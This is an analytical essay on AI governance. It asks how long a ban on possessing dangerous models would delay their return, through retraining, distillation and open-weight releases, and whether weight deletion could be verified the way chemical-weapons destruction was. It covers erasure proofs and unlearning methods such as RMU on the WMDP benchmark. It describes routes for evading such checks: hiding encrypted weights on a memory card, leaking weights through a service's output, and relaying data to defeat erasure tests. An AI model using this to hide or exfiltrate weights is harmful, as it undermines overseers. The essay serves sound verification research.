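If every holder of a banned AI model deletes it, anyone who wants the capability back can train a new model, probably for less than the original developer paid. They can also distil the capability from a model that still has it, if they can query that model, or wait until someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model and download them. Only retraining has a close parallel in the horsepox work. How long a possession ban delays the capability's return depends on how long these routes take and who can use them.

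### Training a new model

AI developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computing power, through better model designs, training methods and data. If a capability takes C₀ FLOP to train today, and this requirement falls by a factor of g every year, then after t years it will take

C(t) = C₀ / gᵗ.

A violator who can afford only B FLOP has to wait until the requirement falls to B, which takes

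t = ln(C₀ / B) / ln g

years. The largest training runs have probably exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). If the banned capability costs that much and the violator can afford 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of it, the wait is about 4.2 years at g = 3, 2.6 years at g = 6 and 1.1 years at g = 60.

A project of 10²⁴ FLOP is also far easier to hide than one of 10²⁶. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, each chip performed roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. At that speed, finishing in a hundred days would take about 29,000 chips for 10²⁶ FLOP but only about 290 for 10²⁴, which a medium-sized company could rent.

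If cheaper chips let the violator double its compute every two years, the wait at g = 3 falls from 4.2 years to about 3.2. A violator who starts with 10²⁵ FLOP waits half as long as one who starts with 10²⁴. A state that already has the chips for 10²⁶ FLOP only has to wait for the training run to finish, not for better methods.

### Where the rates come from

The figure of 3 comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), whose lead author was Anson Ho of the research institute Epoch AI. Ho's team studied models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to predict text equally well halved about every eight months, so it fell by a factor of a little under three each year. This estimate covers pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, but not gains from post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions or to reason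 at length before answering.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at 6 by a different method. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into a single capability number A for each model. They then assumed that this number depends on training compute F as

A = k ln F + b,

where k measures how much extra compute helps and b measures the quality of the methods and data. They estimated k at 0.168 from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each family differ in size but share the same methods. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of

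exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6.

The result is very sensitive to k, which the team estimated from only twelve models. The Llama 2 family alone gives a fourfold yearly fall and Llama 3.1 alone gives a twentyfold one, and the team could not explain the difference. The team's full range for the yearly fall runs from a factor of 1, meaning no progress, to a factor of 50.

The figure of 60 comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which Aaron Scher wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit. For various levels of a public index of AI ability, Scher found the models that had reached that level with less training compute than any model before them, and fitted a line to their compute over time. For models released between 2023 and 2025, a weighted average of the slopes gave a fall in compute of about 60 times per year, while the median was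 16. The slopes ranged from 2 to nearly 30,000, and several of the lines were based on only two or three models. Scher's overall estimate is 20 times per year, and he gives an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

One commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3 had used unusually large amounts of compute for their ability, which would make later models look too efficient. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the average fell to 44× per year and the median stayed at 16×. The commenter withdrew the objection and agreed that 3× was too low for this kind of catching up, but still thought the method was too sensitive to small choices.

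Scher also compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with roughly a tenth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls about fortyfold a year, though a single pair of models is weak evidence of a general trend.

The estimates differ partly because they treat distilled models, which learn from stronger models, differently. Ho and Denain's team tried to exclude them to measure how a model's ability depends on its own training compute. Scher included them because real developers use existing models to train new ones. Scher's choice seems better for assessing a ban, because a violator will use any available shortcut. But his rate depends on developers being able to keep learning from stronger models, and a successful ban would remove some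 of those models.

His figure may also overstate the savings, because reasoning models score higher partly by producing much more text for each answer, which shifts costs from training to inference. Developers also increasingly train their models for the kinds of tests in the index, so newer models may look better than they are.

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho's best guess, counting post-training, is that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 10 each year. His 80 per cent range is 2 to 50, and he warns that his guess could easily change. Across that range, the wait in the worked example would be between 1.2 and 6.6 years.

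| Source | Yearly fall in training compute | What it covers | Wait from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | About 3-fold | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 4.2 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | Most capable models, without distilled ones | 2.6 years |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | All training, as a best guess | 2.0 years |
| MIRI, median | 16-fold | Cheapest models at each level, 2023–2025 | 1.7 years |
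| MIRI, weighted average | 60-fold | Cheapest models at each level, 2023–2025 | 1.1 years |

### Does everyone benefit equally from better methods?

The formula assumes that g is the same at every scale of training. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) challenges this by comparing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. In training runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute to do equally well. At 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, it needed 26 times less. Extending the trend to 10²³ FLOP and adding other improvements gives a total saving of more than 20,000 times. Most of this comes from the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of data, and the benefits of both grow with scale.

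If this pattern holds, each new improvement will save a violator less compute as the requirement falls, and the waits in the table are too short. Some past progress would also be a side effect of rising budgets, since developers got more out of the same few ideas by using them in larger runs. A treaty that stopped budgets from growing might then also slow g. Epoch AI reports a similar finding by a University of Chicago team in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*: the biggest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate.

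The evidence for this is still limited. Gundlach's team ran no experiment larger than 10¹⁸ FLOP, so it extrapolated its figure for 10²³ FLOP across five orders of magnitude. Ho and Denain's team lacked the data to test the question. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026) still listed it as a weakness of current estimates.

*The Closing Window* (2026) warns that regulating compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. A good card running all year performs perhaps 3 × 10²¹ operations. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year (g = 3), one card could train a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today in a little over nine years from now. If it falls tenfold each year (g = 10), that would happen in four and a half years. But these forecasts assume that methods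 which save compute in a large data centre would save as much on one card, which nobody has shown. A model small enough to train on one card also may not be able to hold the necessary knowledge.

Methods also differ between developers. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same ability. Improvements shared across the field made training only 7.5 times as efficient over the period studied. But the compute needed for modest levels of ability fell by a factor of up to 8,000, through shared advances, developers' own techniques and improvements in particular models. The study leaves out reasoning models and uses few tests. If its estimates are roughly right, a violator limited to published methods would progress more slowly than the fastest rates, unless it hired or spied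 on people from the best companies.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents the strongest evidence for a slow rate. It used thousands of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the highest score attainable with a given pre-training budget. On four of six tests, a curve fitted to earlier models also described later ones well, so the best score for a given budget stayed about the same. In mathematics, it kept rising. These results are hard to reconcile with a tenfold yearly fall for every ability, and they raise the possibility that g is large for some abilities and close to 1 for others. All these estimates come from text prediction or general tests, so the rate for a specific ability such as designing pathogens could be different.

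### Copying a model by questioning it

Distillation, which trains a new model on a stronger one's answers, takes much less compute than training from scratch. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97 per cent of the original model's abilities with about 3 per cent of its training compute. At that ratio, distilling a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, although a result from a small, old model may not carry over to a large, new one.

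Such figures count only the copier's compute and leave out the cost of the original model, which someone had to build first. A distilled model also does not usually exceed the model it was distilled from. Another commenter on Scher's post saw this as good news for governance because, if cheap models owe their ability to distillation, nobody can build them until somebody has built the expensive one. On that reading, a ban that stops the expensive model also stops the cheap ones.

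The argument works for a capability that no model has yet reached. Once a model has it, a possession ban must also cover the answers the model has already given. A million answers of a thousand tokens each are about four gigabytes of plain text and fit on a cheap memory stick, so someone could keep them after every copy of the weights was gone. A rule against holding such a collection would be very hard to write, because most of it could look like ordinary text about biology or programming.

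Distillation also requires access to the original model. A developer can refuse customers it distrusts, and Anthropic reportedly barred OpenAI's employees from using its Claude models. After a ban, the only models left to query would be those in exempt laboratories, in countries outside the treaty or in hidden stores. An exempt laboratory that let outside researchers query its model would therefore make distillation possible again, even if the weights stayed inside the laboratory.

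### Waiting for an open-weight equal

For most people, the cheapest way to regain a capability is to use a model that someone else has paid to train. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day, they took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. The average gap in ability was about the same as that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

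Requiring the open-weight model's estimated score to be strictly higher gave a lag of six months. Even that may be too short. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder at the public ones. *How far behind are open models* concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost half. However, some private testers may run open-weight models through outside hosting companies that degrade their performance, which would exaggerate the gap. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on one test, which involves reasoning from photographs about furniture assembly.

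The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measured how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier in hacking ability. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well on 70 short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

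AISI says it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it did not try especially hard to get the most out of them. It also notes that it used only a few simulated networks, none of which had defenders. And it warns that its result can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will match the unusually large jumps that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

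Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, provides some early evidence. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, found that it beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models at turning software flaws into working attacks. The article offers distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, as a possible explanation. If so, distillation may transfer ordinary skills much better than the hardest ones, and the lag for the most dangerous abilities could be longer than the averages suggest. However, Kimi K3 did not refuse to help with the attacks.

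Treaties usually take longer than the several months by which open-weight models lag closed ones. The Chemical Weapons Convention took four years from opening for signature to entering into force, and the Biological Weapons Convention took three. If negotiations began only when a closed model first showed a dangerous capability, open-weight models would probably have it long before the ban took effect, and nobody could recall the copies. To prevent this, governments would have to stop publication of such models during negotiations or agree on the ban before the capability existed.

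The lag continues because companies with large budgets choose to give their models away. If a ban on publishing models bound all of these companies, a violator would have to train its own. But one country outside the treaty with a strong AI company could keep published models available to everyone.

### Cheap to train but expensive to run

A violator also has to run the model, and that cost may fall more slowly. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that prices per token have fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the test and the level of ability. But newer models often use many more tokens to finish a task. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B took much less compute to train than its predecessor but costs more to use, because its price per token is similar and its answers are much longer.

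Gundlach and colleagues allowed for this in November 2025 by pricing whole tests instead of tokens. The price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year. When they looked only at open-weight models, to exclude the effects of competition, and subtracted the falling price of chips, the remaining drop was about threefold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives the figure as 3.22, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.54 to 6.75. That is close to the old estimate for pre-training and well below Scher's.

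AISI's hacking tests also show the cost of completing a task falling. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In another comparison, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, cost $0.28. These are advertised prices, which include any profit each company makes, so they do not directly measure the computing power used.

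Whether inference costs would deter people depends on what they want to do. Scher thinks they mostly would not, and cites a study in which an AI system produced working software exploits for about $24 each. The commenter who criticised his method replied that the absolute cost does matter for tasks that models can barely manage. For instance, Astra's best run on the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness cost about $26,000. A government or criminal gang could pay that many times, while a lone attacker might afford it once, so expensive inference would limit repeated attempts and large campaigns more than a single attack.

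### How much time would a ban buy?

A ban would not delay the spread of a capability that open-weight models already have. If only closed models have it, a ban would delay its spread by roughly four to seven months if other developers remained free to catch up and publish, or perhaps by a year if open models lag further behind on the hardest abilities.

A ban would delay violators longer if every major developer complied and nobody could query a stronger model. A group with a hundredth of the necessary compute would then have to rely on better training methods. If these cut the compute needed by a factor of 3 to 6 each year, the group would wait about two and a half to four years, or longer if the savings shrink at small scales. The yearly rates of 16 to 60 imply a wait of one to two years, but they probably depend too much on help from stronger models to apply here. They fit better if the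 ban covers one narrow capability while ordinary AI development continues, because violators could still learn from legal models that are stronger in every other respect.

All of these rates hardly matter for a government with its own large data centres. It could retrain the model within months of deciding to, using methods it already has, unless a limit on its chips prevented it.

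## Can the deletion of model weights be verified as chemical destruction was?

Deleting a banned model would gain some time even if someone could later retrain it, provided other governments could verify the deletion. The Chemical Weapons Convention made such verification possible for declared stocks of poison gas. The United States destroyed the last munition in its stockpile on 7 July 2023, at a plant in Kentucky. The OPCW then confirmed that its inspectors had verified the destruction of all 72,304.34 tonnes that the parties had declared (OPCW, 2023). Most of it was Russian or American, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*.

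### How inspectors verified the destruction

The process starts with a declaration. The treaty annex reproduced in FAS's *Destruction of Chemical Weapons and Its Verification Pursuant to Article IV* requires a state to give the total quantity of each chemical, the coordinates of every storage site, and the contents of each site, down to the calibre and number of the shells and the weight of chemical in each. The state must have secured the sites by the time it submits the declaration, and from then on nothing may leave them except to be destroyed.

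Inspectors then check the list against the stores. They identify the chemicals, count the munitions, and attach seals and tags that reveal any attempt to remove something. They can open any container and choose which to sample. Until a site is empty, monitoring instruments stay in place and inspectors return at times the state cannot predict, normally with 48 hours' notice.

The state must announce each shipment to the destruction plant at least four hours before it leaves, and inspectors check what arrives. They have access to the plant throughout the destruction. According to the annex published by OPCW, they may verify the type and quantity of chemical going in, the process, the end product and the mutilation of the metal parts. The quantities have to agree at every stage, so a missing tonne should cause a mismatch between two records.

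The law requires destruction to convert the chemicals "in an essentially irreversible way" into a form unsuitable for making chemical weapons, and to leave the munitions permanently unusable. States choose their own method, but they may not dump the weapons in water, bury them or burn them in open pits.

Destruction took far longer than planned. The treaty gave states ten years to destroy their most dangerous weapons and allowed extensions of up to five more, so the final deadline for its original members was 2012. The United States finished in 2023, eleven years late. The slow pace did make the work easy to monitor, because thousands of tonnes had to pass through a few large plants.

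### What Syria left out

Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. The procedure worked for the weapons Syria declared. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) confirms that other countries destroyed all the declared chemicals removed from Syria in 2014, and that inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities.

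Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons was incomplete. Arms Control Today's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* recounts that the government attacked civilians in Khan Shaykhun with sarin in 2017, three years after the declared chemicals had left the country. The OPCW raised 26 issues with the declaration and had resolved only seven by May 2026.

The government of Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, and its successor let inspectors in. Besides the 26 declared locations, the OPCW now had information on more than 100 others that might have been involved. Inspectors interviewed former weapons experts, received boxes of documents and found a chemical warfare agent in decaying, buried barrels. In May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets.

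In June Syria corrected its declaration, adding a production facility, two storage facilities, empty munitions and a chemical used to make nerve agents, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons* (2026). In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs. The search is not over, because in early November they identified what was probably more equipment for making or using chemical weapons, according to SANA's *منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية تشيد بتعاون سوريا في تدمير أسلحة*. Even a cooperative government can lose track of things, as when 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo after the site had been reported to the OPCW.

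A British diplomat quoted in Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Analyzing 34 Sealed Boxes of Documents Handed Over from Syria* said the May discovery proved that Assad had lied about having no active programme after 2014. Old bombs alone would prove only that the declaration was false, since they might have been left over from before 2014. The 2017 sarin attack is better evidence that the programme continued.

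Verifying that a state has destroyed what it declared is therefore different from verifying that it declared everything. Challenge inspections exist for the second task, but someone must first know where to send the inspectors, and as of 2025 no party had requested one. Hidden programmes have tended to come to light because people revealed them. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how a defector exposed the Soviet biological programme and an exiled opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. Syria's hidden programme came to light only after a change of government.

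Destroying 1,300 tonnes of chemicals was still worthwhile, because Assad could not use them again and whatever he had hidden was a smaller arsenal. Deleting most copies of an AI model has no similar benefit, because any remaining copy can be duplicated.

### A terabyte to hide

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up

10¹² weights × 1 byte = 10¹² bytes, or 1 terabyte.

The file of weights fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail. Someone could send it to another country in about two and a quarter hours over a connection of one gigabit per second, which many offices have. Storing each weight in half a byte would halve the file's size and the transfer time but somewhat reduce the model's quality.

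A hidden memory card needs no power, ventilation or guards, and it leaves nothing like the residue that inspectors sampled from the buried barrels in Syria. Encrypted weights look like random data to anyone without the key, so an inspector who found the card could not tell them from an encrypted backup of payroll records.

Using the model takes more equipment than storing it. Running it at a reasonable speed requires about a terabyte of fast memory, which means at least 13 AI chips with 80 gigabytes each, or about half as many newer ones. But the owner does not need the chips while the model is hidden, and can later use chips bought for ordinary work.

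Several steps of the chemical procedure have workable equivalents. A state could declare every machine that holds the model and give inspectors the hash of the file. Inspectors could have the file run on agreed tests in a secure computer to make sure it was not a decoy, and they could seal the machines until it was destroyed. They could not check the quantities, however, because even a perfect count of the declared copies would not show whether there were others.

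Even an honest owner might struggle to list every copy of a model. Developers save many versions during training, keep backups, and load copies onto every group of machines that serves customers. *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan, 2020) studies this problem for companies that sincerely want to delete a customer's data. It defines deletion as leaving the company almost as it would be if it had never received the data. The company therefore has to keep track of everything derived from the data, and it cannot have passed the data to outsiders. An AI developer that had not kept such records from the start would find it hard to reconstruct them when a ban took effect.

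### Proving that a memory has been overwritten

Ordinary deletion would not meet the standard for destroying chemical weapons. When a user deletes a file, the computer usually just marks the space as free, and the data can be recovered until something else overwrites it.

Overwriting may not erase data on flash storage, the kind in memory cards and solid-state drives, because the drive's controller often writes new data to fresh cells and leaves the old contents in cells that the computer can no longer see. *Security of IoT Device* (2022) calls reading every physical block the most reliable way to verify deletion, but rejects it as far too slow and expensive. For a modest number of drives, inspectors could watch a machine shred them, which is the closest equivalent to chemical destruction.

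If the owner wants to keep the hardware, cryptographers have a more elegant method called a proof of secure erasure. Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik introduced it in 2010 for small embedded devices. The simplest version has three steps:

1. The inspector generates a random string exactly as long as the device's whole writable memory and sends it to the device.
2. The device stores the string, which leaves no room for anything else.
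3. The inspector asks for the string back and checks every bit.

*Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) defines successful erasure as a moment when the device's entire memory is identical to the inspector's string.

The method works because random data cannot be compressed. Suppose the device has n bits of memory and secretly keeps k bits of its old contents. It then has only n − k bits left for the string, so it can hold at most 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ different records, although there are 2ⁿ possible strings. Its chance of returning the right one is at most

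2ⁿ⁻ᵏ / 2ⁿ = 2⁻ᵏ.

If it keeps ten bytes (80 bits), the chance is less than one in a trillion trillion. Almost no other claim about AI weights can be checked as rigorously.

Sending so much random data can be slow. At 100 gigabits per second, a data centre with 100 petabytes of storage would need about three months to receive it. Perito and Tsudik's own protocol avoids sending it all back, according to *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025). The device returns a short code calculated from the random data and a key, which the inspector withholds until all the data has arrived so that the device cannot calculate the code during the transfer. In 2011 Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs also reduced the amount of data sent to the device. In their protocol, the inspector sends a short random value, and the device uses it to calculate a long series of labels that should fill its whole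 memory.

A related technique, proof of space, shows that a device has set aside a certain amount of memory. Some cryptocurrencies use it, but it is a poor way to verify deletion. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (2024) explains that, with current versions, a device needs memory proportional to m log m to prove that it is storing m units of data. The proof therefore doesn't cover a large share of the memory, and old data could survive there.

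The main weakness of erasure proofs is that the device might be able to reach another computer during the test. It could then send the random string there, keep its old contents and fetch the string when the inspector asks for it. Every software-based protocol assumed this was impossible until 2019, when Rolando Trujillo-Rasua proposed one that times the device's answers. Light travels about 300 metres in a microsecond, so a device that answers within a microsecond cannot have retrieved the string from a computer more than 150 metres away. That would rule out a computer in another city but not one in the next rack, so inspectors would still have to disconnect the machines and check the cables.

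Wiping a whole data centre also poses a practical problem, because the owner has to move all its lawful data elsewhere first. Much of that data will be encrypted, so an inspector could not be sure that the weights were not in it.

Even a perfect test covers only the device tested. Garg and colleagues note that nobody can prove deletion in general, because a dishonest holder could always have made another copy. They mention two possible exceptions. One is a limit on the holder's storage, which an inspector might establish for a single device but not for a country. The other is quantum storage. In the scheme described by *Proving Erasure* (2019), a customer stores a message on a server in quantum form, and the server can later prove that it has erased the message, because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state. The scheme does not help with AI weights, which developers create and store as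 ordinary data that anyone can copy before the test.

### Leaks and deletion orders

Meta's first LLaMA models show how quickly a developer can lose control of its weights. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted a link on the forum 4chan that let anyone download them through a file-sharing network. The largest model had 65 billion weights, or about 130 gigabytes at two bytes each. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but the file-sharing network had no central server to switch off, and within days hobbyists were running the smallest model on laptops. Inspectors could then have watched Meta wipe its own machines and correctly certified the deletion, but people could still have downloaded the models elsewhere.

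A similar leak happened at the French company Mistral in January 2024, when a compressed version of one of its models appeared online. Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of an early customer and said the leaked copy carried a watermark. Marking each customer's copy can help a developer identify who leaked a model and may discourage others, but it does not retrieve the leaked file.

Both leaks became known because the people responsible published the files. A government that steals or keeps a model has good reason to hide it, so the absence of a public leak is weak evidence that no other copies exist.

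Regulators have nevertheless ordered companies to delete models. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, finalised an order against Everalbum, a photo-storage company that had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition. Everalbum had to delete photos from closed accounts and any models it had developed with users' pictures. It had to destroy the models within 90 days and confirm in a sworn statement that it had done so. In 2022 a court approved a similar settlement with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over data that its app had collected from children. A 2023 order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid also required it to tell other companies to delete what they had derived from its customers' images.

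These orders provide useful legal language. Like the American law on smallpox, they define the banned thing partly by its origin, so a company must delete the model as well as the data it was built from. But they do not show that anybody can verify deletion, because the FTC relied on sworn statements, record-keeping and the threat of penalties rather than searching every drive.

That is probably good enough for a company. A company would gain little from a facial recognition model that it could not openly sell, and an employee who reported a hidden copy could expect protection from the courts. A government would gain far more from secretly keeping a militarily useful model, and it can jail an employee who reports the copy. The FTC's targets also had to give up their models because they had trained them on data they should not have used. None had to give up a model because it was too capable,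 and the temptation to keep a copy would be strongest in that case.

### What the verification proposals cover

Researchers have proposed many ways to check agreements on AI, most of which involve looking for computers or people. Of the eight sets of proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), six include satellite surveillance to find hidden computing capacity, five include monitoring power consumption, and five include protection for whistleblowers. Such methods might reveal a secret data centre, but a satellite could not detect a copy of the weights on a memory card. The paper also notes that its comparison does not establish whether the measures still work as violations require less compute.

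*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of checks, each of which might detect violations on its own. One uses security features inside the chips. Two use added devices, either to intercept the data passing between chips or to measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. The plan covers the use of thousands of chips for several months, so it would not cover a single server running a banned model.

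Baker and colleagues think that states could eventually be confident in such a system, but many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not been tested against a determined cheat. Until those technologies improve, a state could probably get around the chip-based and device-based checks. The methods that rely on people are closer to ready, though nobody knows how well they would work.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose using strong security to keep a model's weights inside one data centre and monitoring that data centre closely. This comes closer to the chemical treaty's sealed stores. The proposal is meant to allow oversight of everything the model does, but it would also make a later claim that the weights had been deleted much more convincing.

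Limits on outgoing data could help with this. The modest commercial service in the earlier example sends out five billion tokens a day, or 20 gigabytes at about four bytes per token. Stealing a one-terabyte model through the service's normal output would take at least 50 days, even if every answer consisted of stolen weights, and a sudden large transfer would stand out. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the link between a data centre and the outside world, which would give inspectors raw evidence to compare with the owner's account of what the computers were doing. Guards would still need to search people for storage devices, and all of this would have to be in place before the model was trained, because sealing a building is little use if a copy has already left it.

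*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) is earlier-stage work. It examines whether an outsider can tell how busy a chip is by giving it demanding calculations and measuring its speed and memory use. The aim was to find out whether such signals exist, not to design a way to enforce rules.

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors question staff, which is a direct precedent for using interviews. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) recommends interviews and secure channels for whistleblowers, because AI research needs relatively few chips and leaves less physical evidence than older weapons programmes did. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out that a data centre involves many people, including cooling technicians and equipment suppliers, any of whom might mention an undeclared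 site.

The number of people matters a great deal. If each of n people who know a secret has a chance p of revealing it in a given year, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them talks is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each person who knows a secret has a 1 per cent chance of revealing it in a given year, a secret shared by 300 people at a data centre has about a 95 per cent chance of coming out within a year. If only three people know about a hidden memory card, the chance is 3 per cent. The chance per person may be much lower in a police state. The Soviet biological programme stayed largely hidden for years despite employing tens of thousands of people, though many of them may not have known its purpose. It is therefore reasonable to hope that whistleblowers would expose a large secret operation, but they are unlikely to expose a hidden file.

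### Which claim could inspectors confirm?

Inspectors could confirm today that a particular machine no longer holds a model by having its drives shredded, and erasure proofs might let them do so without destroying the hardware. This would have some value, because it would take the model out of open commercial use and leave fewer copies to steal. A state that kept a secret copy would have lied to inspectors, and anyone who found the copy could prove the lie.

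If a model has ever been outside a sealed site, no inspection could confirm that every copy has been deleted. The chemical treaty could not guarantee that every weapon was destroyed either, as Syria showed, but a hidden chemical arsenal has to be large to matter in a war. The nearest AI equivalent to verified chemical destruction would be a model trained, used and deleted inside one data centre that inspectors had watched from the beginning. This is technically plausible, but governments would have to agree to it before they knew what the model could do, and it would not cover any model that exists now.

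It may eventually be possible to confirm that nobody is running a banned model on a large scale, because chips are physical objects and an hour of a chip's time cannot be used twice. Scher and Thiergart describe how a data centre could account for what its chips have done and show that too few hours remain unexplained for a violation. This would give inspectors something like the balance of quantities that chemical inspectors rely on, but they would have to find and monitor the chips, and most of the methods still need years of development. Small uses would also go unchecked. A state could keep the weights in a safe and run them on one server with little fear of discovery, and would risk exposure mainly when it tried to give the model to a whole army.

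## Can unlearning stand in for destruction?

Deleting a general-purpose model ends its lawful uses along with the dangerous one. Destroying a chemical shell wastes much less, because the owner can sell the metal as scrap once a plant has drained the agent. Unlearning, which removes chosen knowledge or abilities from a trained model and keeps the rest, seems to offer a similar saving. A company could remove a model's ability to help with pathogens and still sell it to programmers and accountants. If governments could comply with a ban this way, it would cost them far less than deletion, and they might be more willing to sign it.

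### Two jobs with one name

Much of the early work on unlearning was about privacy. Laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation let people ask a company to delete their data, and a model may have memorised some of its training data. *Position* (2026), a paper on the overuse of the term "unlearning", proposes reserving it for removing the influence of particular training data, a task with an exact definition. The updated model should be nearly indistinguishable from one trained on the same dataset without the part to be forgotten.

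The surest way to meet that definition is to train the model again without F. Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues (2022), in *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning*, describe training as a long sum of small adjustments:

θ = θ₀ + Σ Δ_d.

Here θ₀ is the starting weights, θ is the finished weights, and Δ_d is the adjustment training makes after processing record d. Retraining leaves out the records in F and recalculates all the other adjustments. A method that takes less computation subtracts F's adjustments from the finished weights, but the result is approximate because each adjustment also influenced the later ones.

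Developers who want a model to unlearn a dangerous ability have no ready list of records for it to forget. The ability may draw on thousands of papers, textbooks and forum posts, most of them harmless, and forgetting any one of them would hardly change the model. *Position* also warns that many tests reward a model merely for not disclosing something when asked, and can miss abilities that the model derived from the data.

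### Changing a finished model

Most research on removing dangerous abilities still uses *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), which in its published version has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions cover knowledge close to what a weapon-maker would need but leave out the most dangerous material, because publishing it would help weapon-makers.

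The team also developed an unlearning method called RMU. When a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, known as activations. RMU trains the model further to reduce

‖h′(x_f) − cu‖² + α‖h′(x_r) − h(x_r)‖²,

where h stands for the original model's activations and h′ for the modified model's. The first term pushes the activations for hazardous text, x_f, towards a random direction u, scaled by c. The second keeps the activations for ordinary text, x_r, close to their original values, and α sets the balance between the two aims.

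RMU cut the biology score of Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, from 63.7 to 31.2 per cent, where guessing would score 25. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.1 to 57.1 per cent. An earlier version of the method cut the biology score of a larger model, Yi-34B, from 76.3 to 30.9 per cent, but also lowered its MMLU score by about four points. Accuracy fell by a similar amount on 122 biology questions that the team had kept private because they were too sensitive to publish.

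The method also removed too much from Zephyr-7B, which lost the introductory virology and computer security that students and defenders need. The team did not try to remove chemistry knowledge because it was unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage to the model.

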